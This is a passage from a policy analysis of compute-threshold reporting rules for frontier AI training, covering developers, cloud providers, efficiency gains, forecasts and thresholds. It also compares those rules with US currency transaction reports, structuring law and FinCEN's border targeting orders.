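| US proposal, January 2024 | Cloud provider with a foreign customer | A covered transaction, or "knowledge" of one | 15 days; 30 for reports passed on from resellers; 15 for follow-ups and corrections |
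| California SB 53 | Developer | Release, or a safety incident | At or before release; 15 days for incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Development, release, internal use, or a safety incident | Statement on file before development; report at or before release; risk summaries every three months; 72 or 24 hours for incidents |

### When does a run end?

If the developer in the example filed a final report on July 24, the report would list 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixty days of reinforcement learning would then add about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross the American threshold by itself. The reported figure would be accurate for pre-training but well short of the total for the model that people use.

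New York's compute total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training therefore becomes a frontier model if the developer later adds 4 × 10^25, even though neither stage alone crosses the threshold.

The Department of Commerce's January 2024 draft defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but it does not specify whether to add the compute from several stages together. A provider might therefore treat two stages of a model's training as separate runs, each below the threshold, and report neither.

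The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after pre-training starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's life. Developers should generally count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities toward its training total. If a developer privately generates 100 texts and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of helper models that score the main model's answers. Only the developer can separate these categories, so a cloud provider could not calculate the total even if it measured the developer's computing use perfectly.

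The rule is different when another company modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that such a company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, a third is 10^26 FLOP, counting pre-training alone. An outside company that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it would stay below that limit, although this is nine times the threshold for a model trained from scratch.

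The European approach works because the notice depends on crossing a threshold, so nobody has to decide when training has finished. A completion report needs an end date. Lawmakers could use the end of pre-training, which is fairly easy to identify but misses a growing share of the work, or the model's release, which some models never reach. They could also avoid setting an end date by requiring an update whenever total compute grows by a fixed proportion, such as 25 percent. The developer in the example would then file again when its total reached 3.75 × 10^26, about 36 days into reinforcement learning.

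The start of a run may become unclear. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers could move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and its total training compute rises gradually. They suggest that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a training program that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### A short notice first, exact figures later

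Officials don't need every detail on the same day, so a law can split the report in two, as the September 2024 proposal did with its brief notices and follow-up questions. The Federal Register notice estimates the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or more than 330 hours per company if the rule covered 15, the most that Commerce expected. Developers could hardly do that much work within days of crossing the threshold, but they could easily send a name, an estimate and a start date.

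The European system also works partly in two stages. The developer first sends its estimate to the Commission, but records the final figure in its technical documentation, which officials may never see unless they request it.

Combining notices from the developer and the cloud provider would be a better way to discover unknown developers. The developer would send a short notice of the planned run when it committed the chips, and the provider would send another within about five days of the run crossing the threshold. Officials could then match the two. If a provider reported a crossing by a company that had filed no plan, officials would have found either a developer they didn't know about or a customer running finished models on a very large scale. A plan with no crossing might mean that the developer had cancelled the run or moved it to its own data center.

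The five-day limit would also keep the provider's notice useful for longer as clusters grow. On a cluster of 500,000 chips, the notice would arrive during any run larger than about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10^26 under a 15-day limit. The provider would have less time to investigate, so the notice should give a range for the customer's total compute instead of a single figure.

The developer would then report exact figures, perhaps 30 days after pre-training, and update them if the total grew substantially. This second stage is weaker than the first for foreign developers, because the provider can't supply the figures and the developers may ignore an American deadline. A provider could require the final report in the rental contract, but by the time the report is due, the customer has finished its run and may no longer need the chips.

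## Does a compute threshold pick out the runs that matter?

A compute threshold catches the largest training runs, but these are no longer always the runs that produce the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If cloud providers had reported only runs above 10^26 FLOP, officials would not have heard about those models. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also catch many more customers that officials have little reason to hear about.

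### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the first full case for using compute as a regulatory trigger. Their argument rests on scaling laws, which describe the observed fall in a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) as training compute grows. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail in an important job. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these relationships is loose, and that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

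Heim and Koessler prefer a compute threshold to the alternatives mainly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the estimate without reading the developer's code. Cutting compute to stay below the threshold generally makes the model worse, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less useful. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. At an optimistic price of $1.80 per H100-hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 costs $7 million.

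Other measures do worse on some of these points. A developer can change the number of parameters considerably without changing what the model can do. "Effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms, would track ability better, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet.

Erben, Heim and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger runs generally reached lower loss, but they warn that compute doesn't reliably predict how well a model does any single task. Crossing a threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can, for example, break into computers. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, because the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year.

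### Capable models below the threshold

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her argument lacked nuance about what a threshold is for. A first filter can measure risk roughly because closer tests follow, but it must still flag the dangerous models for those tests, and on this point the evidence has shifted toward Hooker's view. Researchers remain divided, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts their papers into those that support well-designed compute thresholds, those that recommend avoiding them, and those that recommend using them only alongside closer measures of risk.

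The most important objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now, and with 10^25 after about 25 months. The true rate is uncertain. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, offers a guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data providing the rest.

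Efficiency gains would undermine a threshold less if developers used them for even larger runs, which Erben and colleagues described as the industry's habit. Anthropic seemed likely to do the same. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed the company's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that many were far below it.

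In a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get under 10^26 by leaving out the later stages. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic also thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, according to the New York Times figures that Parekh cited, so a threshold of 10^26 would still catch some of the leading models.

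The efficiency objection is also weaker for small developers than for large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If most improvements work like this, the compute needed to train frontier models may fall towards 10^25 FLOP, but a company with a few dozen chips won't be able to copy them. A compute threshold would then remain a reasonable way to exclude the great majority of cloud customers.

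### Ability from later training and from use

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total compute. That advice is now outdated. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

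Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model picks up some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation as one way around a threshold. Officials may get a partial warning from the report on the large model, which has to be trained first. But if a different company trains the small model, that company's cloud provider sees only an ordinary job.

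A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could stop training thresholds from working, because a model below the threshold might perform as well as one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test. The chart shows gains across a 10,000-fold increase in compute without a plateau. Ord adds that older models such as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of so much extra compute without a lot of further research.

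Having a trained model reason at length uses little compute compared with training it. Meta's Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If it wrote a million tokens of reasoning on each of a million problems, it would use about 8 × 10^23 operations, or 2 percent of its training compute. A user could therefore greatly improve a model's performance on the few problems that matter to them without coming near any threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules for models in use, finds that existing threshold regimes all depend on training compute and attach no duty to compute used afterwards.

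In its list of large models, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below even 10^25 FLOP.

### From a rare report to a routine one

Some important models fall below the threshold, while the number above it keeps growing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP and listed another 22 that it thought were probably below but couldn't rule out. Where it couldn't calculate a model's compute directly, it inferred the figure from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tried on models with known compute. A later count would be even harder because most developers still keep their training compute secret.

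Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers to 2028. They assumed that global AI workloads would grow about 4.1-fold a year, allocated 40 percent of that computing (30 percent from 2027) to training models for release, and divided it between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 simulations, with the 90 percent range in brackets. The last column gives the increase in the median.

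| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Added above 10^26 that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 17 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 23 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 34 |

If each model above 10^26 FLOP led to one report, officials would have received about one every seven weeks in 2025 and would receive one every eleven days in 2028.

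Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest run instead, projecting its size from investment, chip prices and training time, then uses the historical pattern to estimate how far below it other models will fall. It expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both assume that developers will keep spreading their compute as they did in the past. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the real number for 2026 could be nearer the low end.

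Both forecasts count well-known models that the public can see. Providers' reports would also cover failed runs and models that developers kept private, so officials would probably receive more reports than the table implies.

Falling prices also bring smaller companies over the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, their $70 million run would cost $35 million in 2026 and $7 million around 2031. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports by American banks has similarly come to cover smaller transactions in real terms, because Congress never adjusted it for inflation.

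### Runs on the developer's own chips

Cloud providers can't report training that developers do on their own hardware. There seems to be no published figure for how much frontier training this is, but Epoch AI's list gives a rough idea. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which mainly use chips owned within their own corporate groups, made ten of the list's 33 models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything, made 13. The other ten came from smaller developers such as Mistral and from companies that make AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei. These counts are based on who made each model, and some models may have been trained on someone else's machines.

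The gap is more serious for the largest training runs. The first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. A rule that covered only sales to outside customers would probably have missed it.

Duties on developers close this gap, since they apply wherever the chips are. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no regime with an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. A duty on cluster owners gives officials something to compare those figures with. Erben and colleagues suggest a government database of large clusters and their owners, so officials would know which companies could train a model above the threshold.

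The cluster size that triggers reporting has to match the training runs that officials care about. The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal set the threshold at about 50,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, that many chips take 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. But a company with 20,000 H100s could avoid reporting and still complete a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in about six weeks. If frontier models now need only that much compute, lawmakers would have to lower the cluster threshold along with the training threshold.

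*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all the computing they use, including the chip-hours and purpose of each job. The logs would be a standing record of work instead of customers, and would cover both owned and rented chips. Dean and Larsen think that companies could game the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to around 6 percent.

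### Moving the threshold or adding others

Nearly everyone who defends compute thresholds wants regulators to update them, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper chips, limited staff at the regulator, and evidence that existing models are fairly harmless are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the European Union raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure caught older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year.

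Anthropic supported California's SB 53 with a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. The change would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible.

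The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because Erben and colleagues were worried about how many models a regulator could evaluate thoroughly. Filing and reading a short notice takes much less work than a thorough evaluation, so the lower threshold seems better for reporting alone. But it suits developers more than cloud providers, because a provider's running total for any customer that steadily rents 800 H100s would pass 10^25 within a year.

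A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But if the largest run were GPT-6 Astra's, at nearly 10^27 operations, the threshold would be a little under 10^26 and could still miss many of the Claude models that Anthropic described. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know these figures for their own models and could publish them immediately.

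Some proposals use several thresholds at once. Ord suggests that lawmakers might save the approach by pairing a 10^26 FLOP threshold for pre-training with a second, smaller one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, only four of which give numbers. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting at 10^22 FLOP in one and 10^25 in the other two. The same three limit the size of clusters, and the lowest limit is 16 H100s, well below the drug company's 64 chips.

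A lower threshold for one subject can have the same effect. President Biden's order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At 40 percent utilization, 64 H100s would reach it in about 45 days. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because specialized biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on good data. A cloud provider also couldn't apply it without asking customers what kind of data they were training on.

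Heim and Koessler mainly reply that compute should only be the first filter. Officials would use it to decide which developers to hear from, then use tests of the models to decide what safeguards to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same division and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since a developer loses little by filing a report. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which would never be tested.

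A regulator needs another way to identify those. According to the law's text in *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even without being notified of it. The Commission could look for candidates in public test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests into a single scale, which would let officials compare models that were never given the same test. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating any model that does unusually well for its reported compute. Both methods usually work only after the developer releases the model.

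Pre-training loss has more recently been suggested as a trigger for reporting. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Better algorithms lower loss, so efficient developers couldn't avoid a loss trigger as easily as a compute threshold. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful. Cloud providers also can't measure pre-training loss, so it could trigger reports from developers but not from providers.

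### Which problems do standing records avoid?

Standing customer records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a guess about how much compute will matter. They still have the problems that come from the provider's limited view.

| Problem | Threshold reports | Standing customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make important runs smaller | Officials stop hearing about runs that fall below the threshold | The provider still has the customer's file, and its usage if the law requires logs |
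| A small model learns from a large one | The small model's run usually goes unreported | The customer is on file, but the file doesn't show where the training text came from |
| Ability comes from computation during use | No report, unless the rule counts total use and the customer crosses | The file identifies whoever rented the chips, but not the users of that customer's chatbot |
| More runs cross a fixed threshold | Reports multiply | No change, because every customer is already on file |
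| The developer owns its chips | No outside provider can report | There is no customer to record |
| Compute doesn't show what a model can do | Officials have to test the model | Officials have to test the model |

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for six weeks and uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out to be very good at attacking computer networks. If the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the company does not have to report the run. With standing records, investigators can find out who rented the chips, but only after an attack or a tip gives them a reason to ask. To find such a customer earlier, they would have to ask providers to list every customer who used more than a certain number of chips or operations, which again requires choosing a threshold.

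## What do fifty years of currency transaction reports show?

American banks have filed currency transaction reports (CTRs) since the early 1970s. The threshold has stayed at $10,000, and the reports have become so common that investigators open only a few percent of them. CTRs have never replaced other records, because banks must still identify every customer, keep files for years and report suspicious behavior. Reports on very large training runs would be much rarer and describe much longer events, so only part of this experience applies to cloud providers.

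### How a cash report works

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required financial institutions to report large cash transactions but left the threshold to the Treasury Department, which set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the current rules in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Banks, casinos and money services businesses (which cash checks, exchange currency and send money abroad) must file a report, generally within 15 days, when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day.

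Suppose a restaurant's owner deposits $6,000 in the morning, and an employee deposits another $5,000 for the restaurant at a different branch that afternoon. Since 1987, a bank has had to add up transactions that it knows are by or for the same person, so it must report the $11,000. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so if the employee had withdrawn $5,000 instead, it would have had nothing to report.

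Many banks told GAO that this aggregation rule is among the hardest parts of the system. They must add up transactions by the courier who carries the cash as well as by the business that owns it, and the courier may not have an account at the bank. To notice when a courier's transactions in one day total more than $10,000, a bank must record the courier's name before the total reaches that amount. One large bank therefore collects names for transactions of $500 or more, and a representative of another said that many banks do so for every cash transaction. Three large banks interpret the rule differently and collect no names below $10,000. Because banks can't tell in advance who will appear in a report, some keep records on people who never do.

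The form has 57 fields. Banks must give the name, address and identification number of the people involved. Fields such as occupation, gender and industry code are optional, but the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the system, expects banks to fill them in if they know the answer. FinCEN says it added optional fields because investigators wanted them. Yet GAO estimates from a survey that about 60 percent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender field, and about 75 percent rarely or never use the industry code.

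According to FinCEN, banks file the reports electronically, either one at a time or in batches. The reports go into a central database, which 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies could search directly in 2023. Nine federal agencies could also copy the data into their own systems.

In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to exempt some routine business from currency transaction reports, and the Treasury did so in 1997 and 1998. Banks can exempt other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges and some other businesses. For an unlisted business, the bank must file a form and review the exemption each year. It must also check that the customer earns no more than half its revenue from certain activities, such as gambling or selling cars.

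These exemptions have had little effect. About 6,000 companies are listed on the two main American exchanges, while the reports filed in fiscal year 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use exemptions because doing so takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the report.

### How many reports do investigators open?

Financial institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. They filed more than 167 million in the ten years to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal. Even among reports from 2014, the oldest in that period, agencies had opened only 7.6 percent. When GAO added data from agencies' internal systems, it found that in 2023 the agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the reports filed over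 the previous ten years.

These percentages are only a rough measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, and each counts as opened. An investigator can also read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it. Agencies opened 52 percent of the reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports. GAO suggests that agencies may open these long reports more often simply because they match more searches, and some officials told GAO that long reports are hard to interpret.

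Investigators still value the reports. GAO estimates that 96 percent of agencies used them between 2021 and early 2024, and that 47 percent search them as standard practice in every investigation. Investigators usually begin with a suspect's name and look for accounts or cash movements connected to it. Sometimes the reports prompt the investigation. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened about 35 cases a year from them between 2020 and 2022, or about one for every half a million reports filed, although few other agencies keep such a count.

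In practice, the CTR database works more like standing customer records than a series of alerts. The government holds the records, and only transactions above a minimum size are entered. It is normal for most records in such a database to go unopened. Nobody expects the police to look up most of the license plates on file, and an official in 2014 can't know which restaurant's reports will matter in 2021.

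Other sources contain much of the same information, which is a stronger reason to doubt the reports' value. About 90 percent of agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said that these would have been about as efficient. But IRS officials said that cash reports may contain details that a bank's ordinary records lack, such as who carried a business's cash.

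FinCEN estimates that each report takes about eight minutes and costs about $3.40 to file. At that price, the 20.9 million reports filed in 2023 cost about $71 million, or roughly $63 for each report that an agency eventually opens. Three of the banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed thought the estimates reasonable. Others gave higher figures, between $10 and $81 per report, mostly because managers and compliance staff review the forms. If every filing cost that much, the total would be between about $200 million and $1.7 billion. The American Bankers Association, a lobby group, also told FinCEN that it severely underestimates the burden, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges FinCEN to rethink currency transaction report requirements* (2024).

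### A threshold that nobody raised

Ten thousand dollars in 1972 had the same buying power as about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut them by 65 percent in 2023, because most reports are for amounts not far above $10,000.

A higher threshold would save banks money, but the size of a transaction is a weak guide to which reports investigators open. In 2023 they opened 3.4 percent of reports on amounts above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those on smaller amounts. The type of business filing the report mattered more. Investigators opened nearly 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses but less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions.

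The Treasury set the threshold by regulation, so it could presumably raise the threshold without a new law. In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress told the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022, but it missed that deadline. GAO made four recommendations in December 2024, including that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports. FinCEN agreed with all four, but GAO still listed them as open after asking about progress in September 2025.

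Members of Congress have tried to raise the threshold through legislation. Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced a House bill in March 2025 (congress.wiki). It would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade group that supports the bill. Senators John Kennedy and Tim Scott proposed the same figure that October in the STREAMLINE Act, which would also make the Treasury adjust the threshold for inflation every five years (Office of Senator Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). The Senate bill was still in committee in mid-2026 (PolicySoup, *STREAMLINE Act*), and neither bill appears to have become law.

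In 2026 FinCEN proposed a broad reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programs that left the reporting thresholds unchanged. In a letter sent on June 9, the day comments were due, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) said it was "deeply disappointed" by the omission. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that senior Treasury officials might still raise the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

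In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A bank could file fewer reports under such a rule only if it had good records of its customers' history. As of December 2026, the general threshold still seems to be $10,000.

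The delay is partly because the agencies that use the reports don't pay for them. GAO estimates that 76 percent of law enforcement agencies think a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and 52 percent think a lower one would help them. Some of the banks' representatives want to abolish the reports. *It's time to do away with the obsolete currency transaction report*, written by Baer and Rozansky for the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, says the reports are nearly useless against money laundering.

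### Structuring

Structuring means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report. The 1970 act put the duty to report on banks, and courts later disagreed about whether a customer broke the law by keeping each transaction below the threshold. Congress settled this in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made structuring a crime. A person can commit the offense even with lawfully earned money.

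In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Waldemar Ratzlaf's conviction for splitting a payment of gambling debts, which he had done knowing that banks had to report larger cash transactions. The criminal penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors also had to prove he knew the splitting itself was illegal.

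Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring later that year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a customer knew about the reporting requirement and split the transaction to evade it, but not that the customer knew splitting it was a crime. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that a higher reporting threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the requirement.

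Banks must report suspected structuring, and they filed more than 900,000 such reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many investigators told GAO that the cash threshold is useful partly because criminals attract attention when they try to avoid it. But a bank can notice structuring only if it keeps records of transactions below the threshold. Bank representatives said that customers who simply dislike giving personal information may also cancel a large transaction or split it up. The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report on someone who only wanted privacy.

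### The records banks keep as well

The 1970 act required banks to keep records as well as report large cash transactions, and lawmakers later added further duties:

| Date | What banks must do | Does it depend on a transaction's size? | Gap it was meant to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (rules in 1972) | Keep account and transaction records, generally for five years | For some records | Investigators could not trace money if banks had discarded the records |
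| 1970 (rules in 1972) | File CTRs | Yes, above $10,000 | Large amounts of cash could enter a bank without officials knowing |
| 1987 | Add up a customer's cash transactions over a day | Yes, above $10,000 in total | Customers could split transactions |
| 1992 (rules for banks in 1996) | File suspicious activity reports | Yes, but from $5,000 for most bank transactions | An amount alone doesn't show that anything is wrong |
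| 2001 (rules in 2003) | Identify everyone who opens an account, and keep the identity details for five years after it closes | No | Someone could open an account without adequate proof of identity |
| 2016 (in effect from 2018) | Identify the owners of most companies that open accounts | No | A company could hide the people behind it |

A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends mainly on the bank's judgment. If a small bakery starts to receive large transfers from an unrelated company abroad, the bank may have to report it even though no cash is involved. To recognize that the transfers are unusual, the bank needs ordinary customer records showing that the customer is a bakery and what its account normally looks like. Officials at some law enforcement agencies told GAO that investigations more often begin with a SAR than with a cash report.

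The exemptions for regular customers depend on the same records, because a bank can exempt an unlisted business only if it knows how the business earns its money.

This history does not prove that every threshold report needs standing customer records behind it. Banks identify their customers for many purposes, including stopping fraud, enforcing sanctions and tracing terrorist money, most of which have no close equivalent in reporting large training runs. Still, over half a century Congress kept expanding the requirements for customer records rather than deciding that cash reports made them unnecessary.

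Some banks might prefer an even broader system. GAO asked representatives of 13 banks and credit unions which alternative to currency transaction reports would reduce their work the most. Seven chose filing only suspicious activity reports. The other six chose sending data on all cash transactions directly to FinCEN, with no form to complete. That would spare them from adding up transactions and checking forms, but it would put every customer who uses cash into a government database.

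### The threshold near the Mexican border

The law also lets the Treasury lower the threshold in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025 FinCEN used this power against drug cartels. From April 14, FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025) required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to file a CTR within 15 days for any cash transaction over $200.

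The businesses also had to verify the customer's identity before completing the transaction and keep the records for five years after the order ended. FinCEN's filing software still used the old $10,000 threshold, so under the order, businesses were to ignore its warning about amounts below that.

A cash transaction of $200 may be a cashed paycheck or money for relatives abroad. Reports at that threshold cover much of a small business's everyday trade and in effect give the government a running record of the business's customers. *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that some businesses challenged the order in court.

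In September 2025 FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 and gave businesses longer to file. *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* quotes FinCEN's aim to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses". But the new order also covered a larger area, including two counties in Arizona, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs* (2025). The next order, from March 2026, added parts of New Mexico, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). When FinCEN announced that order, it said the reports should give investigators more leads and help prosecutions.

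The order now in force, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It keeps the $1,000 threshold, allows 30 days to file, and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico, except for some Texas businesses with court injunctions. The covered areas include Albuquerque, which is more than 200 miles from Mexico, and a county on New Mexico's border with Colorado. The measure began as a temporary one in 30 ZIP codes and will have lasted almost two years by the time this order ends, through a series of orders with different boundaries.

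In November 2026, the Treasury's FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower a recordkeeping threshold, EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports. Financial institutions must record and pass on identifying details for transfers of $3,000 or more, and the plan, proposed in 2020, would have lowered that figure to $250 for transfers across the US border. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* calls it controversial. Banks would have held most of those records themselves, so a lower threshold can meet resistance even when the government doesn't receive the data automatically.

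The border threshold was one-fiftieth of the national one. An equivalent cut would lower a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^24. About 160 H100 chips would reach that figure in a year at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. The drug company that rents 64 chips would stay below the lower threshold, but many businesses that will never train a frontier model would exceed it.

### Is cash a good comparison for compute?

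Early accounts of compute reporting, such as the one by Matsakis, compared it to the $10,000 cash rule. The two resemble each other in form, since a company reports a customer when a number passes a threshold, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Cash | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What passes the threshold? | One business day's deposits or withdrawals | A run, or a customer's total use, over weeks or months |
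| How exact is the measurement? | To the dollar | Chip-hours are exact, but the number of operations may be wrong by a factor of two or more |
| How many reports a year? | 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023 | Perhaps a few dozen if only training runs above 10^26 FLOP count, and more if total use does |
| Whom do they usually concern? | Ordinary businesses, such as restaurants and gas stations | AI developers and large users of AI models |
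| How would officials use them? | Mostly by searching for a name | By reading each one when it arrives |
| What happens to a fixed threshold? | Inflation brings in smaller transactions | Cheaper chips bring in smaller companies, while better algorithms let some capable models stay below it |

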